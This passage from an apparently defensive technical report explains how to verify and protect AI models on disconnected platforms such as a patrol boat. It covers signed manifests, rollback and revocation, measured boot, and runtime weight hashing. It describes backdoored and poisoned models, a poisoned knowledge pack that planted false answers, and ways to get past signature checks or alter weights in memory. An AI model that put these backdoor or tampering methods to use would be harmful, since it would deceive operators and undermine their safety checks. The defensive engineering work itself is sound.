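The number α sets the size of the adjustment. With a step of 0.1 and α at 0.5, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.36 and rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3. A weight of 0.31 becomes 0.315 and still rounds to 0.3, so the adjustment mainly affects weights near a rounding boundary.

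Yang, Tsai and Yu report little loss of performance, but in tests by Seo and colleagues the method lowered the scores of four quantised language models on a general-knowledge benchmark by about 5 to 11 percentage points. The method needs no trigger but, like the other repair, doesn't remove ordinary backdoors. Either repair produces a new file, which the depot has to test.

### Converting the model twice

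Two teams can convert the same approved file on separate machines and compare the hashes of the results. If they use the same tools, settings and sample pictures, the hashes should match. If a dishonest engineer on one team, or malicious software on one machine, altered that team's file, the hashes would differ. Software developers call this a reproducible build.

The second team and its equipment add to the cost, as does making the conversion repeatable. Two runs can produce different files because a tool may write the date into the file, and some compilers try several versions of a calculation and keep the fastest. Both teams must fix or record these details, along with the exact version of each tool. *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility* (Tzoumas, 2026), a white paper on military devices, treats the difficulty of independently rebuilding and verifying a model as one of the main risks.

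The two teams' files can match even if both teams used the same tampered tool. Yang, Tsai and Yu mention two attacks that alter the source code of quantisation software, and say that their correction does not cover them. Using different tools would reduce this risk, but the hashes would no longer match, so the teams would have to compare the models' answers instead. Even if the tools are sound, both conversions can activate the same backdoor if it was in the original model.

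### Comparing computation graphs

To catch changes like ShadowLogic's, Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph instead of the weights alone. They also propose a public registry of hashes for trusted models and an automatic comparison of graphs whenever an organisation redeploys a model. A registry could help the depot check a published language model, but it wouldn't cover the boat's custom classifier, so the supplier would need to provide a reference graph for it.

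The comparison lists every operation that one graph contains and the other lacks. ShadowLogic disguised the condition that activated its backdoor, but the extra operations would still appear on the list. Deciding which changes are legitimate is harder, because a compiler may merge two operations or remove one that has no effect. An engineer who knows the compiler has to account for each change.

The depot should compare graphs before compilation, because the compiled file may no longer contain a readable graph. The comparison cannot detect poisoned weights or an altered chip, since both can be present even when the list of operations is exactly as the supplier intended.

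### When the approval no longer applies

The simplest rule is that any change to the weights, the graph, the compiler or the hardware voids the approval. This includes compiler updates that look like routine maintenance, because a backdoor can depend on the compiler and processor. Chen and colleagues built one that worked 99.8 per cent of the time with one combination of the two and no better than guessing with five others.

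The rule should also cover adapters, small files of extra weights that change a model's answers without altering its main file. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that uses only a disguised adapter. If the depot's technicians installed such an adapter, the 14 GB model's hash would still match. Approval should therefore apply to the model and adapter together.

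Most of the repeat tests can run automatically. The marked pictures can be reused, and the tests, comparison and scan might take a day or two of computer time. Staff still have to investigate the differences, and an urgent correction may have to wait. In the meantime, the boat can use the last approved version if its known faults are less dangerous than an untested replacement.

Retraining a model in the field voids its approval, even if nobody intends harm. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a language model's safety behaviour. Technicians who fine-tune the depot's model on new manuals therefore need to repeat its safety tests as well as check that it answers questions about the manuals correctly.

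At sea, the boat could train only on its own answers, which might reinforce its mistakes. A smuggler could also influence the training by sailing past repeatedly. Saving the pictures and retraining ashore is safer. One 200 KB picture of each of the 1,200 vessels reported in 30 days would take 240 MB, and one person could label them all in under four hours. The supplier could then retrain and convert the classifier, and the depot could test the result before the next patrol.

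The delay is a minor drawback for a 30-day patrol. But a ground sensor left out for a year may become less accurate as the seasons change, so its owner may decide that retraining on the device is worth the risk. The owner should then treat the sensor's reports as coming from an unapproved model until someone can test the new version.

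## What do hashes, signatures and provenance records prove?

After the depot approves the converted classifier, a technician copies it to a drive and carries it to the boat. Someone could swap or alter the file on the way, and checking hashes and signatures on the boat can detect this. The depot can run the same checks on files from the supplier. They show that a file is the one its publisher signed, but not that the model is good.

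### From a hash to a signed manifest

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The boat can therefore compare the file's fingerprint with the approved one instead of comparing all 50 million bytes.

A hash on its own protects the boat only if the approved value arrives by a safe route. If the drive carries both the classifier and its hash, an attacker who replaces the classifier can also replace the hash with one that matches.

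A digital signature avoids this weakness by using two keys. The supplier keeps a private key secret and gives customers the matching public key. A signing program uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the hash. An attacker who replaces the classifier can calculate a new hash but can't sign it without the private key. The public key has to reach the boat safely only once, and the boat can then use it to check every later file.

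A model usually consists of several files, and a hash of the weights alone would not reveal a change to the boat's list of labels. Publishers therefore sign a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, an IETF document by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, explains that one signature on the manifest is enough because the hashes inside it tie the files to the signature.

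The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a manifest format for AI models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists its parts as file hashes, optional notes and a signature that covers the whole manifest. The manifest can include weights, settings, datasets and the files that divide text into tokens. The signature is stored separately from the model files, so signing a model doesn't change it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* adds that the format packs the manifest and its signature into one file, so users don't have to keep two files together.

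### Checking a model without a connection

The chip maker NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* lists four steps for customers: install a verification program, download the model and its signature, download NVIDIA's public certificate (a file that ties a public key to a named owner), and run the check. Only the last step works without a network, so the depot would have to do the others on a connected machine and carry the files across the air gap.

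If the model, certificate and verification program all arrive on one drive, the depot has the same problem as with a hash stored beside its file. Whoever prepares the drive could sign a model with their own key and include the matching certificate, or include a program that always prints "Verification succeeded". The depot should therefore get the program and certificate by a different route, before any model arrives. NVIDIA recommends checking the program's own hash, and staff could compare the certificate's hash with one the supplier reads out over the telephone.

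The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, has the same requirement. Each updater must ship with its trusted root keys, and TUF doesn't cover how to deliver those first keys safely.

With the program and the key in place, the depot can check a model in four steps:

1. The program takes the publisher's public key from the depot's own store of trusted keys. It accepts a certificate supplied with the model only if a key in that store vouches for it.
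2. It uses the key to check the signature on the manifest.
3. It hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest.
4. It rejects the model if any file differs, is missing or does not appear in the manifest.

At 500 MB a second, hashing takes 28 seconds for the depot's language model and a tenth of a second for the classifier. The boat should repeat the check after the technician copies the files. Moran and colleagues recommend verifying at every start-up, because an attacker might replace a file after it passes a check but before the device uses it.

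A passed signature check means that someone with the private key signed this manifest and that the files match it. It doesn't show who trained the model. NVIDIA's article shows a catalogue page for Meta's language model Llama 3.1, with a badge marking the model as signed. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but the customer still relies on NVIDIA to have obtained the right ones from Meta.

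OMS works with an organisation's own certificates, a plain key pair, or "keyless" signing through Sigstore, an open-source service. In keyless signing, the signer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs with a temporary key. A public log records the event. The depot can check the stored evidence offline if it already has Sigstore's root certificate. But Sigstore's *Security model* notes that long-term trust in the log depends on someone monitoring it. The depot can't search the log for signatures that a thief made in the supplier's name. A plain key that the depot receives in person is easier to manage on an isolated network.

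### When the signer is compromised

A signature is only as reliable as the computer that makes it. Moran and colleagues describe a company that locks its private key inside a security device but connects that device to a server on the internet. An intruder who takes over the server can sign files with the key without ever seeing it. They also describe malware on a developer's computer that alters a file just before signing. In both cases the signature is valid, so the customer can't tell from it that anything is wrong.

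Requiring two signatures makes such attacks harder. In Moran and colleagues' scheme, a device can refuse an update unless both its author and a separate party that qualified it for use have signed it. The boat could require signatures from the supplier and the depot's testers. A thief with the supplier's key could then sign a bad classifier but could not get the boat to install it. The protection is much weaker if both keys are on the same server or if the testers sign whatever the supplier sends.

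Signatures on long-lived equipment may also have to withstand future quantum computers. Campbell reports that the US timetable for national security systems calls for quantum-resistant signatures on software and firmware to be preferred from 2025 and used exclusively from 2030. A sensor fielded in 2026 may still be in use then. These signatures are larger, which slows down the boat's radio but matters little on a drive, where 3,309 bytes add less than 0.01 per cent to a 50 MB file. For software signing, the timetable specifies methods in which each private key can make only a limited number of signatures. A supplier that signs a few models a year won't run out, but it must make sure that restoring its signing computer from a backup doesn't make it reuse a one-time key.

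### What provenance records add

A provenance record is a signed account of where a model came from and what was done to it. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) proposes building such an account from individual claims by named signers. The simplest claim is that a particular model has a particular hash. For the boat's classifier, the claims might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

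| Step | What went in | What came out | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | General model 41f…, ship pictures 9c2… | 200 MB classifier a70… | Supplier's training team |
| Quantisation | Classifier a70… | 50 MB classifier 3eb… | Supplier's conversion team |
| Approval | Classifier 3eb… | Test report d28… | Depot's testers |

The depot can check that the output of each step matches the input of the next. If the testers' claim contains any hash other than 3eb…, they tested a different file, or someone changed the classifier without recording it. This check also works for the conversion, which legitimately changes the file's bytes and so makes comparison with the original hash useless.

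An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the datasets, general models and software that went into a model. In a proposal on the code-sharing site GitHub, the user ralphbean distinguishes it from a signature, which protects the files, and from a provenance record, which describes how they were built. The bill is most useful after an incident. If investigators find that someone poisoned a collection of ship pictures, the depot can search its bills for every model trained on that collection.

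A signature on a provenance entry shows who made the entry but doesn't show whether it is true. A supplier that trained on pictures from public websites could claim in the record that it used only pictures from its own cameras, and every hash and signature would still match. The depot could test the claim by repeating the training on the listed pictures and comparing the results, but it would need the pictures, the exact settings and a repeatable training process, and few customers are likely to have all three.

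Even honest suppliers can provide incomplete bills. The boat's supplier may know which general image model it used but not which pictures that model's publisher collected. If the depot has 40 models, five of them trained on the poisoned collection, and only three of their bills mention it, a search of the bills will leave two bad models in service. If suppliers write "unknown" where information is missing, the depot can include those models in its investigation instead of assuming that they are unaffected.

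A record can also go missing. ralphbean asks whether a model's signature should cover the hashes of its other records. If it doesn't, someone can remove an inconvenient record and the model's signature will still be valid. The depot can guard against this by deciding in advance which records it requires and rejecting any model that is missing any of them.

A signed claim that turns out to be false is still useful evidence, because the signature ties it to the signer. The Coalition for Secure AI leaves each customer to decide which signers to trust, and argues that this makes it easier to respond to a compromise. If the depot caught the supplier in a false claim, it could reject all of that supplier's models until it had reviewed them. In 2025, OMS did not yet record training data sources or hardware details, which Maruseac and colleagues describe adding as future work.

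### Unaltered, current and sound

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis distinguish between claims about a file's integrity, freshness and content, and point out that a signature covers only integrity. A valid signature is therefore not general proof that a file is safe, though people often treat it as one.

| Claim about the model | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is unaltered | A valid signature and matching hashes | The publisher may have replaced this version long ago |
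| It is current | A sequence number and an expiry date | The newest version may be poisoned |
| It is sound | Tests, scans and control of the training data | A rare trigger may have escaped all of them |

A poisoned classifier can satisfy the first two rows. If the poison was in the training pictures, the supplier will sign the bad model in good faith and issue it as the latest version.

### Old versions with valid signatures

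A signature remains mathematically valid after the publisher withdraws the file. For example, version 7 of the classifier might mistake launches with orange floats for fishing boats, and version 9 might correct this. A smuggler's accomplice who kept a copy of version 7 could still load it onto the boat, and its signature would pass. TUF's *Security* calls this a rollback attack.

The usual defence is a sequence number that goes up with every release. The publisher puts it in the signed manifest, so changing it invalidates the signature. The device stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower, such as version 7 after it has installed version 9.

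This defence is weaker on a device that has missed several updates. If the boat still runs version 5, it will accept version 7 as newer, because it has no record of version 9. Moran and colleagues list this as a separate threat to devices that have been offline for a long time. Their remedy is an expiry date in the manifest, which lets a boat with a trusted clock reject version 7 once the date has passed. They also suggest showing the date to the user and asking for confirmation, though this doesn't help when the user is the attacker.

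An attacker can also keep a device on an old version by withholding new ones, which is called a freeze attack in TUF. To counter this, TUF uses an automated process that regularly signs a short statement identifying the latest release. A device that stops receiving fresh statements can detect that something is wrong. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular "heartbeats" by far the most controversial part of the framework and describes the threat they address as narrow. Heartbeats are of little use at an air-gapped depot, where they stop between courier deliveries even when nobody is attacking.

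TUF works better for a device that has missed a change of keys. Each new file of root keys needs signatures from enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. A device that holds version 3 of the file can reach version 6 by checking versions 4, 5 and 6 in order. The courier has to bring all three, because version 6 alone may have no signature from a key the device already trusts.

A recent file can still be the wrong one for a device. A supplier may use the same key to sign one classifier for colour cameras and another for thermal cameras. The boat could load the wrong one without an error message and misidentify most of the objects in view. Moran and colleagues recommend putting identifiers for the vendor and device type in the manifest so that the device can reject files meant for other equipment. They suggest defining the type by details such as hardware revision and software version,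 rather than by a product name that may cover several incompatible versions.

A related attack combines files from different releases. Version 8 of the classifier might use output number 3 for "launch" where version 7 used it for "fishing boat". An attacker who paired the new weights with the old label list would then make the system label launches as fishing boats, even though the supplier had signed both files. A manifest that lists the weights and labels together prevents this, provided the device rejects partial updates.

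*A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF standard, sets the order of these checks. The device verifies the manifest's signature and confirms that the update is meant for it before fetching and installing anything, then verifies what it has installed. The draft allows the manifest and the new files to travel as a single file, which suits delivery by drive. If the latest valid version fails, the device may fall back to the one before. An attacker might exploit this by making the latest version fail, so the depot should delete versions with known dangerous faults from the boat's storage.

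The depot will sometimes want to go back to an older classifier when a new one performs badly. The sequence number is in the manifest, not in the weights, so the supplier can put the old weights in a new manifest with a higher number. The boat will then accept them as an authorised update.

The parts of OMS that Maruseac and colleagues describe include no sequence number or expiry date. Someone who downloads an old model from NVIDIA's catalogue and verifies it correctly would still have to find out whether NVIDIA has since replaced it. OMS covers only integrity and origin, so the depot would need to add its own rules for version, expiry and compatibility.

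### Why revocation fails offline

If a thief copies the supplier's private key, the supplier adds the key to a signed list of revoked keys and starts using a new one. Connected devices can get the list within minutes. The depot gets the list from the next courier, and until then it will accept a malicious classifier signed with the stolen key. If a courier comes every 30 days and the supplier is equally likely to revoke the key on any day, the depot accepts the key for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. A ground sensor that nobody has visited for a year could still accept a key that the supplier revoked 11 months ago.

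An attacker who prepares the courier's drive can leave out the latest list of revoked keys. Numbering and dating each list lets the depot tell that its copy is old, but not which keys the supplier has revoked since. The depot could refuse all new models until a recent list arrives. This is sensible if the current classifier works, but it also blocks urgent corrections.

When a key is revoked because it was stolen, either the supplier or the thief may have signed the models already in use, and their signatures look the same. If the depot kept its own record of the hashes it accepted before the theft, it can tell which files the thief cannot have signed. Sigstore's signed timestamps can show whether a model that the depot receives later was signed before the theft.

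Expiry dates limit how long a device trusts a key or model without outside contact, in line with TUF's principle that trust "should expire if it is not renewed". If the boat's classifier stops working seven days after its last contact with the depot, a sound model will shut down with 23 days of the mission left. To cover the mission and a return that is ten days late, the expiry period has to be 40 days, but a bad model will then keep running until the boat is back in port. A device's expiry period can't be shorter than its longest expected gap in contact, so expiry protects least on the platforms that are hardest to reach.

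The depot can use expiry to block new installations without disabling the installed model. In TUF, an expired file stops an update but doesn't switch off software that is already running. Campbell suggests that login credentials lose privileges in stages while a platform is out of contact. Moran and colleagues add that the last update for a product should have no expiry date, or the device may end up with no valid software.

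### The Raspberry Pi experiment

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested these defences on the Raspberry Pi 5 they used to study offline language models. They updated only "knowledge packs", which are collections of reference documents with a search index, and left the language model's weights unchanged. The original pack held 950 passages from encyclopaedia articles and a signed manifest of hashes.

The researchers compared two verifiers. The simpler one accepted a pack if any key in the device's store had signed it and the file hashes matched. The layered one also checked the sequence number, expiry date and list of revoked keys, and whether the pack suited the device's embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. Both accepted a valid new pack. The results for nine attacks and a poisoned pack were:

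| Pack offered to the device | Signature and hashes only | Layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
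| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Search index from another build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Poisoned content with a valid signature | Accepted | Accepted |

The simpler verifier let through six of the nine attacks, and the layered one stopped them all. The additional checks raised the median verification time only from 4.53 to 4.55 milliseconds. The device needed about 29 minutes to process the passages for its search index, which is a good reason to build packs ashore and only verify them on the platform. The verification times are for a small pack already in memory. A 14 GB model would take much longer because the verifier has to read and hash every byte.

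The layered verifier did not stop all nine attacks at first. Its original code checked whether the key named in the manifest was on the revoked list, but accepted a signature from any key in the store. An attacker with a revoked key could therefore sign a pack, name the current key in the manifest and pass verification. The researchers found the mistake during a review, corrected it, added the case to their tests and reran them all. A depot that writes its own verifier could easily make the same mistake, and testing only with valid updates would not expose it.

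Rejecting nine known attacks is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers chose the attacks and corrected the verifier before the final run. They assumed without testing that an attacker can't reset the stored sequence number, that updates to the list of trusted keys are genuine, and that the device uses the same bytes it has verified. They also created the signing key on the device, whereas a real publisher would keep it elsewhere. Both researchers work for a company that sells software in this field, though they released their code and data for others to check.

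### A valid signature on poisoned content

The poisoned pack cut the language model's correct answers from 30 to 0 and led it to repeat 14 planted answers. For each of the 30 questions, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis wrote five short passages asserting the same wrong answer, then added all 150 to the original pack. They signed the new pack with the proper key and gave it a higher sequence number. Both verifiers accepted it, as they should have, because it was current and compatible and had not been altered since signing.

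Of the 16 questions that did not produce a planted answer, the model declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to the other. The false passages filled an average of 2.9 of the three places for reference text, which left little room for other passages.

Three later checks examined the search results and the model's answers, but they stopped only one of the 14 planted answers. One check blocks a question if no passage resembles it closely enough. The false passages repeated the questions almost word for word and scored 0.80 on average, above the cut-off of 0.50. Another check, which looks for the answer's wording in the passages, stopped the one planted answer that did not get through. The last check, which uses a small language model to judge whether a passage supports the answer, rejected none of the planted answers because the researchers had written the passages to support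 them.

The figures of 14 and 13 depend on the questions, the number of false passages and how this model uses reference text, so they do not measure how often poisoned weights would deceive a user. The result for signatures does apply to weights, because a verifier performs the same calculation on the bytes of a manual and the bytes of a classifier, without checking whether a passage is true or a weight is harmful.

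Model weights are harder to check than a written manual. A mechanic reading a manual may recognise that a tightening torque is wrong, but Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights".

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that publishers have to establish whether content is trustworthy before they sign it. The depot can likewise withhold its own signature until the final file has passed the painted-marking tests, the scan and the comparison with the original. Its signed approval should also list each test it ran and the hash of the file tested. An investigator who later finds a yellow square on a launch can then see whether the testers tried that marking.

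## What can a disconnected platform check about its own model?

At sea, the boat has to run any further checks itself, and a compromised computer can report that it is sound. Suppose a program on the boat compares the classifier's hash with the approved one at every startup. Someone who can replace the classifier can probably also replace that program with one that always reports a match. A second program that checks the first could be replaced in the same way. The chain of checks therefore has to start with something the attacker can't change, which engineers call a root of trust.

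The boat's root of trust could be a few kilobytes of start-up code in read-only memory and a small security chip. A common type of chip is the trusted platform module (TPM), which stores keys and signs statements. An intruder who controls the operating system can send commands to the chip but can't read its private keys. If either the start-up code or the chip can't be trusted, the other checks on the boat prove very little.

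### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot stops a device from running unapproved software. The read-only code checks the bootloader's signature and runs the bootloader only if the signature is valid. The bootloader does the same for the operating system, and the operating system does the same for the program that runs the classifier. That program can then check the classifier's signed manifest. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey that described secure boot as practical even on microcontrollers, which have far less computing power than the boat.

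A flaw in any of the early programs can defeat the whole sequence. In the 2026 talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov, a researcher at the hardware security company Eclypsium, demonstrated a way around secure boot on Nvidia's BlueField 3, a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a separate computer inside a server that takes over networking and security work. Lyakhov then used the DPU to attack the memory of the server it was supposed to protect.

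Measured boot, which gathers the evidence for remote attestation, keeps a record of what the device loads, whether or not the software has approval. Each program sends the hash of the next one, called a measurement, to the security chip before starting it. The chip has a register that starts at zero when the computer restarts. Software can't write a value into this register directly. It can only ask the chip to join a new measurement to the old value and hash the two together:

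new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

For the boat, the sequence might be:

- R₁ = H(0 ‖ hash of the bootloader)
- R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ hash of the operating system)
- R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ hash of the program that runs the classifier)
- R₄ = H(R₃ ‖ hash of the classifier's files)

Suppose someone has altered the operating system. The bootloader measures the system before starting it, so R₂ is wrong. The altered system can then send the chip the approved hashes for the last two steps, but R₃ and R₄ will still be wrong because each depends on the value before it. To reach the approved R₄, the attacker would need to find a measurement that produces it, which is practically impossible.

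The last measurement should cover the label list and the computation graph as well as the weights. A changed R₄ shows that something differs but not what, so the boat also logs each measurement. An investigator can repeat the calculation from the log, check that the result matches the value in the chip, and see which measurement was unexpected.

### Sealing the decryption key

A record is useful only when compared with the approved values. Sealing lets the chip do this without a person or a link. The depot encrypts the classifier and stores the decryption key in the chip, which releases it only when the register contains the approved R₄. With sealing, the last measurement is the hash of the encrypted file, because the boat has to measure the file before it can decrypt it. If anyone has altered the software or the file, the chip doesn't release the key and the boat can't open the classifier.

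Sealing doesn't stop an attacker from supplying a different classifier that needs no key, so the program that runs the classifier must reject unencrypted files. If an attacker changes the program to accept them, R₃ also changes, and any later comparison will show the difference. The chip can't stop the altered program from running, but secure boot can, so the two methods work best together.

A routine update to the operating system changes R₂ and every value after it, so the depot's technicians must seal the key to the new values before the boat leaves. If they forget, the boat may be unable to open its classifier the first time it restarts at sea. They should restart the boat at the dock after every update to check that the classifier still opens.

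Encryption alone can keep a model's weights secret without revealing whether someone has changed them. *Tessera* (2026), a design for streaming encrypted weights into an AI processor, acknowledges this limitation. Someone who can write to the memory can flip bits in the encrypted data and corrupt the decrypted weights without triggering an alarm. A supplier that advertises encrypted weights may be protecting its own property more than the customer's mission. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works on models that run on users' devices and found that half of the defences dealt with theft of the model or other intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attacks.

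### Counters and clocks

A device rejects old versions of a model by storing the highest sequence number it has accepted. If it keeps that number in an ordinary file, an attacker can restore an old copy of the file along with the old classifier. A security chip can instead provide a monotonic counter, which only goes up. Once the boat has installed version 9 and raised the counter to 9, it will reject version 7 even if an intruder has rewritten everything on its drive. The memory behind such a counter wears out after a limited number of writes, so the counter is suitable for a few model releases a year but not for numbering every picture.

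An expiry date works only if nobody can turn back the platform's clock. In his design for disconnected platforms, Campbell names clock rollback as an attack on credentials that lose their privileges over time, and the same attack would keep an expired classifier in service. Satellite navigation can supply the time, but an opponent can jam or fake its signals. The boat could instead carry its own battery-powered clock. A clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses 52 seconds in 30 days, which is negligible for an expiry date.

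If the clock has no battery, the boat can store the latest time it has recorded in protected memory and reject any earlier time. An attacker who switches the computer off for a week can still leave the clock a week behind. Turning the clock forward could also make a sound classifier expire in the middle of a patrol. The boat should therefore report a sudden jump in either direction as a fault instead of simply accepting the new time.

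### Attestation to someone nearby

Remote attestation needs a verifier, which can be a device near the boat instead of a server ashore. Before departure, a technician can connect a tablet to the boat by cable and use it to send the challenge and check the signed register values. A crew that meets the boat at sea could do the same, and so could another boat over a short-range radio that an opponent is less likely to detect or jam.

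The tablet needs the approved values and the public key of each boat's chip before it leaves the depot. A compromised boat might forward the challenge to a sound boat and return that boat's answer, which would pass if the tablet accepted any genuine chip. Checking the answer against the key for the boat being inspected prevents this.

Suppose two boats meet every three days and check each other. If someone tampers with one at a random moment and the change shows up in its measurements, the other boat will detect it a day and a half later on average, instead of at the end of the mission. Campbell proposes a related idea, peer validation, for detecting false sensor signals, and lists collusion between peers as a threat. An intruder who controls both boats can make each one report that the other is untampered, so the boats should save the signed evidence for the depot to check later.

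### The gap between loading and running

These start-up checks cover only what the boat loads. The classifier then stays in memory for up to 30 days, and if someone edits it there, the measured-boot register does not change. The boat can close the smaller gap between checking a file and loading it by reading the file into memory once, then hashing and using that copy.

In a November 2026 study, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues found a gap of this kind in Apple's built-in models. They changed 16 bytes in the weights of a small model that predicts how to present events to the user. Apple's software loaded the edited file, and the model switched from one prediction to another on seven of eight test inputs and was evenly split on the eighth. In the code they inspected, the researchers found no check on the weights when the system loads or uses them.

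They did this on a simulated iPhone that they had jailbroken, meaning they had removed the manufacturer's restrictions. Apple protects these files with a seal over the whole system volume, which the device verifies at start-up. Jailbreaking let the researchers make the volume writable until the next restart, which brought back the original predictions. On an ordinary iPhone, even an intruder with full administrator rights could not have made this edit. The researchers believe that someone who controlled the start-up process could make such a change last.

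The study shows that a well-designed start-up check can leave a model with no protection afterwards. The 16-byte edit replaced nearly 8 per cent of the study's 208-byte weight file, so the result doesn't show that 16 bytes would be enough to change the boat's 50 MB classifier in a useful way. The team also called the model directly and did not observe any Apple service acting on a wrong prediction. Agyemang and colleagues say that hashing each file when the system loads it would have caught all their edits with little overhead. They did not report the missing check to Apple, because exploiting it requires administrator control.

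A load-time hash would not catch a change made later in memory. Eclypsium demonstrated such a change on an Nvidia computing platform in October. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the company altered a model's weights while it was in use. One altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute and the user sees no sign of it.

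The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches either the server's DPU or its baseboard management controller, a small computer for managing the server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. Nvidia said that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN found them credible. One described the method as fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access, in which one component reads or writes another's memory without going through the main processor.

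Nvidia's answer and the experts' comments are compatible. The method is old, but a language model gives the attacker a new target, because a small change to its weights can alter its advice without stopping the machine. The depot's server is more exposed to this attack than the boat because it is more likely to contain a DPU or a management controller. The air gap keeps out attackers on the internet but not someone on the depot's own network. Technicians should turn on the memory protections, put the management controller on a separate network or disconnect it, and recheck these settings after every maintenance visit.

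Research on memory bit flips shows that data in memory can change even when nobody edits a file. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers such work on Nvidia graphics cards, and in *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tested physical interference on small AI computers. Horvath and colleagues found that a fault during loading can last until the next restart, while the stored file remains intact.

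### Hashing the weights again

The direct remedy is to hash the weights in memory at intervals and compare the result with a trusted value. At 2 GB a second, this takes 7 seconds for the depot's 14 GB language model and 25 milliseconds for the boat's classifier. Hourly checks would take up 0.2 per cent of the depot machine's time, and checks every minute would take up nearly 12 per cent. The boat could check its classifier every ten seconds using only 0.25 per cent of its machine's time.

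Hashing speed depends heavily on the hash function and the hardware. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash a language model with 1.6 billion weights. If each weight takes four bytes, that is about a quarter of a gigabyte a second, and the depot's model would take nearly a minute. Their system hashes models on a graphics card and was up to 269 times faster. However, they designed it to check a model as it loads, and they assumed that any tampering had happened before then.

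Horvath and colleagues accept that hashing every weight before each answer would be too slow. They suggest checking only the parts most important to safety, or running the check at set times or when the model is idle. Checking selected parts is risky for the boat because nobody knows which weights an attacker would choose. The depot could instead divide its language model into 60 parts and hash one each minute. Each hash takes about a tenth of a second, but an altered part could go unnoticed for up to an hour.

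Timing matters if the attacker can undo the change. Suppose someone alters the depot's model for ten minutes and then restores it. A full check on the hour will miss this if the attacker knows the schedule. One check at a random moment each hour has about a one-in-six chance of catching it. The boat's ten-second check would catch nearly any change that lasted long enough for a launch to sail past.

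The depot also needs the right reference value. Some programs rearrange or round the weights as they load them, as in one of the set-ups Horvath and colleagues tested, so the hash of the weights in memory won't match the hash of the file. Technicians can instead load the approved model on a trusted machine of the same type and use the hash of the weights in that machine's memory. If a model retrains itself on the device, no fixed value will work. Agyemang and colleagues describe a similar problem with three kinds of Apple model that the device can update, where a personalised file and a tampered one look alike without a signature.

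A periodic check needs protection because an intruder who can write anywhere in memory, as in Eclypsium's attack, can change the checking program or have it hash a clean copy of the weights instead of the ones in use. The check should therefore run on a separate processor or in an isolated part of the main one, with its own access to the memory the model uses. *Tessera* proposes a stronger method for the future. It would divide the weights into blocks, hash each block, and repeatedly hash the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. The device would keep only this root in its most protected area, check each block on its way to the AI processor, and block any that didn't match.

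Such a hash tree would be manageable in size. With the 8,192-byte blocks Gan and Ghodsi used, the classifier has about 6,100 blocks, and the boat could check any one of them with 14 hash calculations. The language model has about 1.7 million blocks, and checking one would take 22 calculations. It is unknown whether this is fast enough in practice, because *Tessera* leaves the full design and timing for later work.

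*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a simpler system on a test vehicle. The vehicle's computer periodically hashes the image detector's weights and settings, including the list that matches outputs to labels. If the hash changes, the computer records the time, switches to a backup detector and restores the trusted files without restarting. The boat could do the same, provided its check covers the copy in memory as well as the files on the drive. It should save the altered weights before replacing them, since they may be the only evidence of what the attacker wanted.

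Restarting the boat's computer every night would also remove a change that exists only in memory, because the classifier would load again from the verified file. The change would then last about a day at most, even if every periodic check failed. Error-correcting memory fixes some accidental faults sooner, but Horvath and colleagues say that small AI devices often lack it and that it can't always correct clusters of flipped bits.

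### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test runs stored inputs through the model and compares the outputs with recorded ones. Unlike a hash, it also tests the program, the settings and the chip. If "launch" and "fishing boat" are swapped in the label list, a hash of the weights won't change, but the test will return "fishing boat" for a stored picture of a launch.

Suppose that a change alters the answers to a fraction f of inputs. As with acceptance tests, if k pictures are independent and resemble the boat's normal traffic, the chance that at least one of them reveals the change is:

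1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of inputs affected (f) | 10 tests | 300 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.03% | 1% |

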